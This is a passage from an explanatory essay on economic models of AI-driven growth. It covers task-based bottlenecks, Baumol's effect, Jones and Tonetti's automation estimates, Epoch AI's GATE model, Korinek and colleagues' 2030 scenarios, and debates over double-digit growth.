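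With several technologies and several kinds of capital, the condition for accelerating growth depends on a matrix, M, instead of a single exponent. Each entry in M gives the percentage by which the yearly addition to one input rises when the stock of another rises by 1 percent. Growth accelerates if the largest eigenvalue of M is greater than 1. This means that when all the inputs rise together in the right proportions, the yearly additions to them rise by a larger percentage than the inputs do.

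To apply the condition, Davidson and colleagues need the labour share, the strength of diminishing returns in each area of research, and the share of tasks that AI can do. They find that growth becomes explosive, meaning it keeps accelerating, once AI can do 13 percent of tasks in every sector.

A simplified calculation shows how the number can be so low. It assumes that AI can do a share f of human tasks everywhere and that the supply of AI labour rises by 1 percent. The table shows how much additional AI labour each use eventually generates, assuming a labour share of 0.6, a return of 1 for software, and the returns above for chips and TFP.

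| What the AI labour does | Further rise in AI labour |
|---|---|
| Software research | 1f percent |
| Chip research | 5f percent |
| Production of goods | 1f percent |
| Research on other technology | 0.5f percent |
| Total | 7.5f percent |

The last two uses raise output, part of which is invested in more chips and part in ordinary capital, which raises output again. The loop sustains itself when 7.5f is greater than 1, that is, when f is above about 13 percent. Most of the total comes from chip research, where diminishing returns have been weakest. In this calculation, automating a task in chip research has five times the effect of automating one in goods production, and in Davidson and colleagues' fuller model about ten times.

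Long-run growth rises slowly at first and then very steeply as the share of tasks AI can do, f, increases. Under the same assumptions, growth is multiplied by (1−f)/(1−7.5f), so it doubles when AI can do about 7 percent of tasks and is nearly nine times as high at 12 percent. Davidson and colleagues put the doubling at 8 percent.

The low threshold depends on the model's assumption that enough of the work AI does can make up for a shortage of the work only people can do. Davidson and colleagues say that real economies have bottlenecks, which would make growth fade as AI labour became abundant, unless AI took over new tasks fast enough. Even without bottlenecks, output could take many decades to take off if the economy were just above the threshold. In one illustrative case, which also ignores bottlenecks, output becomes infinite within six years, but that case assumes AI does all software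 research and a small share of tasks elsewhere.

### The long-run record

Economists have seen a similar loop before, in which population was the input that grew with output. In a 1993 study that Ord discusses, Michael Kremer found that growth over the past million years had been roughly proportional to the size of the population. For *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman took estimates of world output over 12,000 years and fitted an equation that allows growth to accelerate. In its central projection, output reaches infinity in 2047. Davidson's 2021 report used this fit as one reason to take explosive growth seriously.

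The projection is weak evidence about the coming decades because it extends a curve past the point where rising output stopped leading to more people. The history is more useful as a test of the mechanism, and it suggests that growth can accelerate when the supply of researchers rises with output.

If research rises in line with output and the return to research is 0.32, as Bloom and colleagues estimate, growth accelerates when the exponent on the other accumulable inputs is above 1 − 0.32, or 0.68. Erdil and Besiroglu use this threshold. In a farming economy where landowners received a third of income, the exponent would have been about 0.67, just below the threshold. In an economy with AI workers where land earns 5 percent of income, it would be 0.95. So the low return to research in the economy as a whole prevents acceleration if human labour remains essential, but not if output can buy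 more workers as well as more machines.

### How much research could add by 2030

A working paper from the Anthropic Institute by Anton Korinek and colleagues reaches a very different result for the next few years. In all three of its scenarios, faster research raises output per worker by well under 1 percent by 2030. Korinek also co-authored the model with the 13 percent threshold.

Research spending in this model is a share of GDP, about 3.5 percent in 2024 and rising slowly. AI increases research by making the economy larger, so a 5 percent rise in GDP pays for 5 percent more research. That raises TFP growth by at most 5 percent, for instance from 1.00 to 1.05 percent a year.

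Even in the most extreme scenario, in which GDP in 2030 is 32 percent above the no-AI path, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent higher by that year. A permanent increase in research of that size would eventually raise the stock by about 10 percent, but ideas accumulate over decades.

Korinek and colleagues say this is likely a lower bound, because the model omits important feedback between research and automation. In the model, new ideas make people more productive but do not help AI take over more tasks or do them better. The scenarios fix AI's progress in advance, so that progress already includes any speed-up from AI improving itself. The model also leaves out rapid advances in robotics and stops at 2030.

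The small number is therefore poor evidence against an acceleration in AI research, which the model cannot produce. It is better evidence that, even if AI greatly increased research on medicines, materials and machines, most of the benefit to output would come after 2030. Any large effect before then would have to come mainly from AI doing existing work.

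## How tasks that stay with people limit growth

The output AI can add by doing existing work depends on the work it leaves to people. A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, as Jones points out in the essay that Conversable Economist discusses, but the people using it are not 100 million times more productive. Someone still has to decide what to calculate, and economists call such tasks bottlenecks or weak links. Michael Kremer published an early model of them in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

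### The task model

In a task model, output comes from many tasks, and either people or machines do each one, whichever is cheaper. The usual equation is

Y = [average of Y_i^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y_i is the amount of task i that gets done. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential.

The equation is easiest to follow at σ = 0.5, where it becomes

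Y = 1 / [average of 1/Y_i]

Suppose the economy does one unit of every task, so output is 1, and AI then makes half of the tasks free and unlimited. For those tasks 1/Y_i falls to zero, so the average of 1/Y_i across all tasks falls to one half and output doubles. Further progress on the same tasks adds nothing, because 1/Y_i is already zero. If σ were 1 or more, unlimited output of even a small group of tasks would make total output unlimited.

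Output rises further if the workers whose tasks AI has taken over move to the remaining tasks. With half of the tasks left, each gets twice as many workers, which doubles output again. If labour is the only input and AI makes a share β of tasks free, output multiplies by

(1/(1−β))^(1/(1−σ))

This follows from the model in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026). The table shows the factor by which output increases at several values of σ.

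| Share of tasks AI makes free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.6 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| 50% | 2.7 | 4 | 5.7 | 16 |
| 90% | 27 | 100 | 316 | 10,000 |

At σ = 0.5, output roughly doubles when AI takes over 30 percent of tasks, quadruples at 50 percent and increases a hundredfold at 90 percent. If workers could not move to the remaining tasks, output would increase only 1.4-fold, 2-fold and 10-fold.

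Bottlenecks limit how high output can go, but the growth rate depends on how quickly AI takes over tasks. Output that doubles over ten years grows by about 7 percent a year, while a quadrupling requires about 15 percent and a hundredfold increase about 58 percent. Over thirty years, the same increases require about 2.3, 4.7 and 17 percent a year.

If AI takes over a constant fraction x of the remaining tasks each year, growth stays at about x/(1−σ). At σ = 0.5, growth of 30 percent a year requires AI to take over 12 percent of the remaining tasks annually. After ten years, output would be nearly 14 times as high, and people would still be doing more than a quarter of all tasks. Explosive growth can therefore begin long before full automation, but it ends once automation stops.

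Jones and Tonetti also calculate what happens if workers stay where they are. Software is about 2 percent of US GDP, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2 percent at σ = 0.5 and less than 1 percent at σ = 0.3. If AI did all cognitive work, which they take to be half of all labour and a third of GDP, output would rise by 19 percent at σ = 0.3.

The second figure, 19 percent, seems very low for such a large change, partly because the calculation assumes that the former cognitive workers stay idle. If they moved into physical work and doubled the number of people doing it, the same equation would give a gain of 48 percent. If investment then doubled the stock of machines as well, output would be about 2.4 times its starting level. The 19 percent is therefore a reasonable estimate of the immediate gain but a poor estimate of the eventual one.

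### Baumol's effect

As some tasks become cheap, people spend a larger share of their income on whatever stays scarce. Economists call this Baumol's effect, after William Baumol, who studied the cost of live performance in the 1960s. Performing a string quartet takes as many players and minutes as it ever did, but the players' pay has to keep up with pay in industries where productivity is rising. Concerts therefore become more expensive compared with manufactured goods.

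The shift in spending slows growth, because total growth is an average across tasks, weighted by spending on each. Suppose half of all tasks grow by 30 percent a year and the other half by 1 percent, with σ at 0.5 and spending split equally at first. Total output grows by 13.7 percent in the first year. Ten years later, the fast half receives 7 percent of spending and growth has fallen to 2.7 percent. After another ten years, growth is 1.1 percent, although the fast tasks are still growing by 30 percent a year.

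Growth lasts only if machines keep taking on new tasks. In 2019, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used the task model to study AI. In their model, automation continues at a pace set outside the model, but bottlenecks can still hold growth back. However, growth can become explosive if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

Later work by Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu explains how an economy can automate for a long time without its aggregate statistics changing. Automating new tasks raises capital's share of income, while improving existing machines makes them cheaper and lowers that share. If the two effects cancel out, growth and the capital share stay steady. This fits the US record of 2 percent growth through many waves of new machinery.

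### How much of past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti use the task model to measure what automation has done for US growth since 1950. A company switches a task from people to machines when the machines become as cheap as the people, so at that moment the switch saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because the machines keep improving faster than the workers would have. This gives

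TFP growth = baseline + capital share × gap

The gap is the difference between how fast machines improve at their tasks and how fast people improve at theirs. The baseline is the rate at which people improve plus any growth unrelated to automation.

Neither appears directly in the national accounts, so Jones and Tonetti start from labour productivity, adjusted for labour's share of income. In the private business sector it grew by 2.3 percent a year. Concentrating workers on fewer tasks, as in the example above, contributed to that growth. The share of tasks left to people shrank by 1.7 percent a year, which at σ = 0.3 accounts for 1.7/0.7, or 2.4 points. Subtracting this leaves a baseline of about −0.1 percent a year. Nearly all of the sector's TFP growth of 1.2 percent a year must then have come from the gap. With a capital share of 0.35, machines must have improved about 3.6 points a year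 faster than people.

The gap is at least 3 points in each of the five industries Jones and Tonetti examine, from 3.2 in agriculture to 9.5 in computer manufacturing. A baseline near zero is less surprising given that the accounts have already removed the effect of better education. Jones and Tonetti argue that, without a computer, a graduate today would probably not be much better than one in 1950 at writing essays or inverting matrices.

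Jones and Tonetti's figures are lower bounds if companies tend to automate tasks that use at least as much labour as the average remaining task. They defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as long calculations, are often easy for machines.

No statistical agency has records of which tasks machines did in 1950, so Jones and Tonetti asked Deep Research, an AI research tool from OpenAI, to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far companies had automated each one in each decade. By its estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023.

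Jones and Tonetti then suppose that machines kept improving at their historical pace but took on no new tasks after 1950. In that case, 87 percent of TFP growth up to 2023 would have disappeared because of Baumol's effect. The tasks machines already did would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen from 35 percent in 1950 to almost nothing in 2023, and further improvements in machines would have added little to growth. In reality, the share rose to 42 percent. Freezing automation in 1987 would have removed 20 percent of later TFP growth in the computer industry and 57 percent in the car industry.

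The 87 percent figure falls to 57 percent at σ = 0.1 and rises to 134 percent at σ = 0.5, which would mean that productivity fell. The estimates from the AI tool, Deep Research, matter even more than σ. If the true rate of automation was half its estimate, the gap for private business drops from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the argument that automation drove growth largely fails. Jones and Tonetti plan to refine the instructions and repeat the exercise many times. The abstract of an earlier version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), put the gap at 5 points or more instead of 3.

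### Projecting automation forward

To study future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Part of output pays for research, which produces ideas. Ideas improve machines much more than they improve people, so machines take over more tasks, output rises and research gets more money.

Two sets of numbers give very different results in the model. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern of private business. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent above its old trend. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in computer manufacturing. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

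The difference comes from the strength of the feedback, Φ. When total output rises by 1 percent, the extra research and machines it pays for eventually raise output per person by Φ percent. Growth accelerates without limit if Φ is greater than 1. Φ is 2.06 in the computer case and 0.95 in the historical case.

The historical value is too close to 1 to tell from the measurements which side of the threshold the economy is on. By Jones and Tonetti's approximation, the economy would cross it if the automation rate rose from 1.7 to about 1.75 percent a year. But growth changes so slowly near the threshold that crossing it would make little difference to growth over the next fifty years. Even at a value of 0.95, growth would eventually reach 19 percent a year if the population kept growing by 1 percent a year.

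They also vary the long-run outcome: machines take over every task, people keep 3 percent of tasks forever, or people's share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. In the historical case, the three paths look the same for about 75 years. After that, full automation leads to explosive growth, while permanent bottlenecks eventually bring growth down to 0.5 percent a year, the assumed rate at which people improve. So if automation keeps its historical pace, whether some work will always need people makes almost no difference to growth this century.

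Jones presented updated results in a May 2026 talk. The historical case barely changed, but growth in the computer case reached 7.3 and then 13 percent, up from 6.1 and 9.6 in the March paper. Bayesian Investor's critical blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (July 2026) dates the 13 percent to 2040 and gives σ as 0.2.

The dates in the computer case are better read as years since machines everywhere started to improve like computers than as a forecast for particular years. The March version begins in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the long-run US rate, and the real economy did not speed up like that. If the dates are read as elapsed time, income would become infinite about 40 years after the improvement starts.

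### An economy that builds AI workers

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) describes a model that also has σ below 1 but produces much faster growth. It follows money through the economy in a loop:

1. Investors spend part of world output on chips and on research into better chips and software. Together these determine "effective compute", the amount of computing adjusted for how efficient the software is.
2. Some of the compute goes into training. The larger the biggest training run, the larger the share of tasks AI can do.
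3. The rest runs the trained systems. Dividing the compute used on a task by the amount needed to match one person gives the number of "digital workers" on that task. Harder tasks need more compute per worker.
4. Digital workers and people add together within each task, and the tasks combine with σ at about 0.6. Ordinary capital and a fixed input such as land then turn this labour into output.
5. Higher output pays for more investment, and the loop starts again.

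TFP from everything except AI stays constant, so faster growth comes entirely from the larger supply of labour. The model includes rising costs for expanding the chip supply quickly. It also assumes that a single planner with perfect foresight chooses all investment to maximise people's consumption over time.

Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, with the default settings, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent requires AI to be able to do about 50 to 70 percent of tasks. The labour-only example shows why this is possible. At σ = 0.6, making 30 percent of tasks free raises output 2.4 times, and if that takes five years, growth averages about 20 percent a year. Growth can therefore be very fast for a few years even while the other 70 percent of tasks are a bottleneck, but it stays that fast only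 if AI keeps taking over more tasks.

Potlogea and Ho call the default result of 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely, and they added three restrictions to slow the model down. These assume that AI companies capture only part of the value of their research, that investors see an even chance that automation will stop at 30 percent of tasks, and that workers never change tasks. With all three, world output still grows by 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak.

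The model's weakest point is investment. Its planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about 24 percent of world output, because full automation would replace labour that now earns about $50 trillion a year. Restricting research returns and adding investor uncertainty lowers the share only to about 15 percent, still far above actual spending. Potlogea and Ho take the gap as some evidence that the world is investing too little, but they accept that the model may be wrong in ways investors can see. An error in the model seems at least as likely, since it leaves out the slow spread of new technology through companies and the robots that physical work would require. Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* lists calibrating the model to real-world data as future work.

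### Why the two models disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about the pace of automation. Jones and Tonetti's historical rate is 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks a year, and their computer case starts at about 4 percent. Automating 30 percent of tasks in five years requires about 7 percent a year. The simple labour-only formula shows how much of the difference in growth comes from the pace of automation and how much from σ.

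| Remaining tasks AI takes over each year | Growth at σ = 0.3 | Growth at σ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 2.5% | 4.3% |
| 7% | 11% | 20% |

Changing the pace multiplies growth by more than four, while changing σ nearly doubles it. The pace therefore matters more in this calculation, although Bayesian Investor says that Jones's slow growth comes almost entirely from the elasticity.

Jones and Tonetti base their pace of automation on history, while Epoch AI bases its on expected growth in compute. Most of that history comes from before modern AI, and the data end between 2017 and 2023. Growth in compute shows how quickly AI might become able to do tasks, but not how soon companies would use it for them. Jones gives self-driving cars as an example of a slow transition. They were still spreading more than 20 years after a US military research agency held a race for driverless vehicles in 2005.

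The models also differ in how many AI workers the economy has. AI needs chips to do the tasks it has learned. GATE's planner puts up to a quarter of output into building chips. Jones and Tonetti instead keep investment in all capital at 20 percent of output, and the effective supply of machines grows mainly because the machines improve. Trammell and Korinek's estimate, mentioned earlier, is that the chips that existed in early 2026 could run perhaps 10 million AI workers, less than 1 percent of the world's workforce. At that scale, even AI that can do 30 percent of tasks could have little effect on output.

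Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, suggests adding digital workers to Jones and Tonetti's model as a separate input with its own investment. Machines in that model can already replace people completely within a task, so the addition would matter only if digital workers could multiply faster than ordinary capital or do tasks that ordinary capital cannot.

Coey also criticises how the model treats research. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task, but companies have strong reasons to direct research at bottlenecks, where Baumol's effect concentrates spending. The model also treats ideas about AI like any other ideas, so it cannot represent AI that improves itself. Finally, Coey points out that people often use AI as a tool within a task. If AI makes a nurse or an electrician more productive, it weakens the bottleneck without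 automating the task. Including these three effects would raise predicted growth, but Coey has not modelled by how much.

In a review of GATE for Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub praises its treatment of chips and software but objects to its constant σ. AI that helps experienced staff by doing their routine work might later be able to manage or replace them. Golub suspects that many of the model's results would not hold if σ changed over time or differed across the economy. He also notes that automation may create new tasks, such as taking part in trials of AI-designed drugs, and that these tasks could become bottlenecks.

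Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks GATE is much too cautious. In his view, its assumptions effectively ignore AI that is faster or better than people, including how such AI might affect how quickly companies can build chip factories. Even GATE's most aggressive preset is slower than what he considers most likely. GATE also omits any effect of AI on research outside computing, which makes it more cautious. Jones and Tonetti's model allows for faster growth in this respect.

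### What the evidence shows about σ

Nobody has measured σ across tasks directly, so Jones and Tonetti infer it from studies of how easily companies substitute capital for labour. Sebastian Gechert and colleagues reviewed such studies in 2022 and argued for an average of 0.3, after correcting for publication bias and differences in method. Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval found 0.5 to 0.7 in 2021, and Alwyn Young found about 0.4 to 0.5 in 2025.

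These estimates are probably too high for σ. When wages rise, companies buy more machines for the tasks machines already do, and they also automate some additional tasks. The estimates include both responses, but σ covers only the first. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat the estimates as upper limits and use 0.3. GATE's 0.6 is near the top of the range of published figures.

Computers provide a separate check on whether σ is below 1. Their price has fallen steeply and companies use them everywhere, so if computing could easily replace other inputs, its owners should receive a growing share of income. The share of income that US private businesses paid for information technology rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent. Baumol's effect predicts such a fall when σ is below 1. The fall doesn't help much in choosing between a σ of 0.3 and one of 0.6,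 since the share would fall in both cases.

The argument for applying these estimates to AI is that σ describes how tasks fit together, whoever does them. A hospital needs both diagnosis and nursing, even if software does the diagnosis. But the estimates come from moderate price changes, when businesses were organised around human staff. If diagnosis became free, hospitals might reorganise in ways that need less nursing per patient, for instance by treating illness earlier. Past data contain few changes that large, so they cannot rule out a higher σ in the long run, or a lower one if the last tasks left to people are the hardest to do without.

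σ loses its importance as a limit on human work if AI and robots take over every task that growth requires. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for at least several decades, and give the examples of calming a patient with dementia through the night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor expects machines to be more productive than people by about 2030 at whichever of those tasks growth depends on, and growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, limited by energy more than by labour. That forecast extends rapid progress on computer-based tasks to physical work, where the evidence is much thinner. No estimate of σ can settle the disagreement, because it is about when machines will be able to do the work.

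## Dated forecasts, from fractions of a point to double digits

Forecasters can base their estimates of the pace of automation on the tasks AI can do now, rather than on history or the growth of compute. They estimate how many of those tasks companies will give to AI by a certain year and add up the savings. These forecasts range from less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to growth of 15 percent by 2030.

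### One formula, two answers

Suppose companies spend $100 on a task and AI cuts the cost to $70. The economy can then produce the same output with $30 less of labour and machinery. A theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978 extends this to the whole economy. For small changes, TFP rises by the proportional saving on each task multiplied by that task's share of GDP. If AI saves only labour, the total is

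TFP gain = exposed share × share used × cost saving × labour share

The exposed share is the part of the economy's tasks that AI could do or speed up. The share used is the part of those tasks in which AI pays for itself. The cost saving is the average reduction in labour costs where companies use AI, and multiplying it by the labour share gives the reduction in total costs.

In 2024, Daron Acemoglu and, separately, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put numbers into this formula and got answers that differ tenfold. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, a web page and calculator updated in November 2026, lists their inputs side by side.

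| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share used | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points | about 10 |

The inputs each differ by at most a factor of three, but the differences all shift the result in the same direction, and they multiply. The exposed share matters most. If Acemoglu had used 60 percent for it and changed nothing else, the gain would have been 2 percent over ten years, or 0.2 points a year.

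According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), Aghion and Bunel relied on estimates of what GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, could do with additional software built around it, while Acemoglu judged that most tasks exposed to AI were of low value, that AI could not yet do them reliably, or both. Aghion and Bunel also gave a range of 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year and warned that the gains would probably be temporary unless AI also automated research.

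Most other forecasts from the same period fall between these two or not far outside them. Karger and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to labour productivity growth over ten years in the most exposed countries. They also cite a projection from the Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting model at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise GDP by only 1.5 percent by 2035.

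The 2024 forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. Their inputs describe AI systems far weaker than today's, and the formula holds those inputs fixed for a decade. It also counts only savings on existing tasks, so it leaves out new products, faster research and the extra machines companies buy when AI makes machines more useful.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues start from the same multiplication but let the inputs grow. They count "instances" of tasks, such as the review of one contract, because a company may use AI for some contracts and not for others. They estimate that in mid-2026 AI affects 14 percent of the economy's tasks and people use it in 10 percent of the instances of those tasks, so AI has a part in 1.4 percent of all work. They then assume that both shares follow S-shaped curves to values they choose for the start of 2030.

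| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Instances of those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| TFP above the no-AI path | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| GDP above the no-AI path | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
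| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

The no-AI path is the course the economy would have taken without AI, with growth of 2 percent a year. In the substantial scenario, the formula gives

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

Here 0.6 is the labour share, 0.30 the share of tasks and 0.40 the share of instances. The 0.45 is the cost saving in logarithms, equivalent to a 36 percent fall in cost or a 57 percent rise in productivity. TFP therefore rises by about 3 percent. The formula is an approximation, and the exact solution is slightly lower.

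GDP rises by much more, 8.3 percent, because companies also install more machines, leaving the capital stock 13.8 percent above its no-AI path. By the growth accounting described earlier, TFP contributes about 3 percentage points of the increase and the additional capital about 5.5, while higher unemployment subtracts about half a point.

AI that replaces workers creates far more demand for capital than AI that helps them, because machines have to do the work that people were paid to do. The two add equally to TFP if the cost saving is the same. In Korinek and colleagues' approximate equations, the substantial scenario raises GDP by about 9 percent, but it would raise GDP by only about 5 percent if AI just helped workers.

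The extreme scenario requires the share of work done with AI to rise from 1.4 to 30 percent in three and a half years, a twentyfold increase. The substantial scenario requires a ninefold increase and the modest one a threefold increase. The 15.4 percent growth also comes from the steep part of an S-curve. Korinek and colleagues limit AI to cognitive work, which makes up about 62 percent of all tasks, so growth would slow once AI had spread through those tasks.

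The scenarios have no probabilities attached. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the public version of the work, the extreme case would likely require both AI that can improve itself and rapid adoption.

### What the scenarios leave out

The model leaves out rapid advances in robotics, financial crises, business cycles and any effect of falling wages on spending. It also doesn't model saving decisions, and instead assumes that the supply of capital grows when its return rises. Investors may come from anywhere in the world.

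The model leaves out saving, which is a serious omission. Its capital stock is worth about 3.5 years of output. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock is 56 percent above the no-AI path, so the extra capital is worth about two years of GDP. Investors would have to supply nearly all of it between mid-2026 and the start of 2030, which would take roughly half of GDP each year on top of ordinary investment. The substantial scenario would need about 14 percent of GDP a year.

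Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume more capital than five years of saving at historical rates would provide. They reason that much of this capital would be compute, which companies can finance on world markets and build in a year or two. That may provide enough capital for the substantial scenario, but the extreme one would require an investment boom with no precedent in a rich country. With less capital, GDP would rise by less.

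Anthropic, which published the work, sells AI models and benefits if people expect them to be important. The 14 percent figure comes from records of how people use Anthropic's own model, Claude, though Korinek and colleagues count conservatively. Acemoglu and Benjamin Moll were among the outside economists who commented on a draft, and Anthropic reports several criticisms that remain open. Some reviewers thought the extreme scenario was better described as a thought experiment. Others thought the modest scenario understated what the data already show, and more than one thought the economic model underestimated how far AI could speed up technological progress.

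Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 and entered their answers into the model. The median answers imply a GDP about 10 percent above the no-AI path in 2030, close to the substantial scenario. About a tenth of respondents hold views that match the extreme scenario. About 30 percent expect AI to save no time, even on tasks that suit it.

### Five conditions for double-digit growth

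People who work on AI often expect faster growth than in the substantial scenario. Moll and Imas quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who writes in his essay *Situational Awareness* that growth could reach 30 percent a year or more within the decade. They also quote Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, who advises people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas read this as growth of 100 percent a year.

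Moll and Imas think an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, and they accept that a textbook growth model can produce double-digit growth once capital replaces labour. But they object that such models depend on five assumptions that must all hold. They think 4 to 5 percent growth is a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, though they stress that the uncertainty is enormous and that they are not making a forecast. Imas also works for an AI company; the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel introduces him as director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind.

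**Automation has to be fast, but it does not have to reach the whole economy.** Speed is the harder condition to meet, since Moll and Imas expect long and variable lags between what AI can do and what it adds to GDP. The twentyfold increase in the extreme scenario shows how fast adoption would have to be. AI takes part in only 30 percent of work in that scenario, and Potlogea and Ho got even faster growth from GATE at the same share.

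**For growth to stay fast, people have to keep spending on what AI produces.** If they spend their gains on things that machines cannot make, Baumol's effect holds growth back. Moll and Imas give the examples of messy jobs, scarce physical inputs and "relational" goods, which people value partly because another person provides them. *What will be scarce?*, an essay on Imas's blog, predicts that workers will move into such services much as 40 percent of the American workforce once moved from farms to factories and offices.

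The size of this effect depends on how much people spend on such things. Suppose they spend 30 percent of their income on goods and services whose output grows by 1 percent a year. For the whole economy to grow by 10 percent, everything else must grow by about 14 percent. If the share is 60 percent, everything else must grow by 23.5 percent. Nobody knows how strongly people will prefer human providers once the alternative is cheap and good. Davidson and colleagues argue that fast automation of new tasks could offset the effect.

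**Fast growth depends on AI not causing cyber incidents that destroy a lot of value.** One large attack would lower output but might not change later growth. Attacks would have to destroy about 4.5 percent of the economy's productive capacity every year to cut growth from 10 percent to 5 percent. Damage on that scale is possible, but it is more a risk to growth than a reason to expect slow growth.

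A burst of growth lasting a few years doesn't seem to require AI to automate research and make technology improve explosively. In the extreme scenario, growth reaches double digits with almost no help from faster research in the wider economy. Research on AI itself may still have to speed up, since AI would otherwise struggle to improve as fast as the scenario requires. Sustaining such growth for decades would also require faster progress in other technologies.

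The remaining assumption is that someone buys the output and that companies invest to produce it.

### Who would buy the output?

If AI moves income from workers to the owners of capital, households may spend less, because workers spend a larger share of their income than owners do. Fornaro and Wolf (2026) model this in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*. In their model, automation raises the amount the economy could produce but lowers workers' share of income. The resulting fall in spending can leave demand below what the economy could produce and cause a slump.

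In the extreme scenario, the labour share falls from 60 to 45 percent of income. Workers as a group earn almost what they would have earned without AI, and nearly the whole increase in GDP goes to owners of capital. If, for illustration, workers spend 95 cents of each dollar and owners spend 50, moving 15 percent of GDP from workers to owners reduces consumer spending by nearly 7 percent of GDP. Unless other spending replaces it, companies will sell less and lay people off.

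*Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, another essay on Imas's blog, uses an island economy to illustrate the problem. Workers catch fish and pick coconuts, using nets and ladders that belong to a few owners. The owners eat ten fish and ten coconuts a day and want no more. When nets that work by themselves replace the fishers, the fishers switch to picking coconuts. They still earn wages, fish becomes cheaper and output rises.

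If machines pick the coconuts too, workers have nothing left to sell. The machines could feed everyone, but the owners already have all they want and gain nothing by running them for people who cannot pay. Output falls to what the owners eat, even though the island could produce far more than before.

The island's output collapses because the owners want nothing else and nobody taxes them. If they wanted houses, boats or medical research, they would spend their income and output would keep rising. If a government taxed the owners and gave the money to the workers, the workers could buy the fish and coconuts. Korinek and colleagues note that in the extreme scenario, such transfers could in principle leave everyone better off.

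Owners can also spend their income on more machines. The extreme scenario requires investment of roughly half of GDP a year, many times the 7 percent fall in consumption in the illustration. An economy that invested this much would run short of savings before it ran short of buyers. Owners who wanted wealth for its own sake could sustain such a boom for a long time by using machines to make more machines.

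Most companies build factories and data centres because they expect to sell the products. If falling wages make them doubt that they can, investment may drop at the same time as consumption. This cannot happen in Korinek and colleagues' model, where prices adjust and companies can always sell what they make.

Central banks can respond by lowering interest rates, which encourages investment and consumption. Fornaro and Wolf find that this can turn an AI slump into an AI boom, although AI also makes it harder in the short run to keep both inflation and unemployment low. Weak demand is therefore a good reason to think the transition to an automated economy could go badly, especially if wages fell quickly and governments reacted slowly. It is a much weaker reason to expect a permanent limit on growth, which would require rich owners to refuse for decades to consume or invest more, and governments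 never to tax them.

Of Moll and Imas's five conditions, only fast adoption and enough spending, on investment as well as consumption, look essential to a few years of double-digit growth. The others affect how high growth goes and how long it lasts. The conditions also depend on one another, since AI good enough to automate research would probably spread faster. Multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent would therefore understate the chance of fast growth.

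Still, even 4 to 5 percent growth would be exceptional. The US economy grew 4.7 percent in 1999, the fastest year of the dot-com boom, and in Moll and Imas's baseline, growth would stay around that level for 10 to 15 years.

### A bet on 15 percent

In August 2026 Moll bet on his view. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. The fast-growth side wins if inflation-adjusted US GDP per person grows by at least 15 percent within a year at any time up to the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 on this against $40,000 from Moll. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho.

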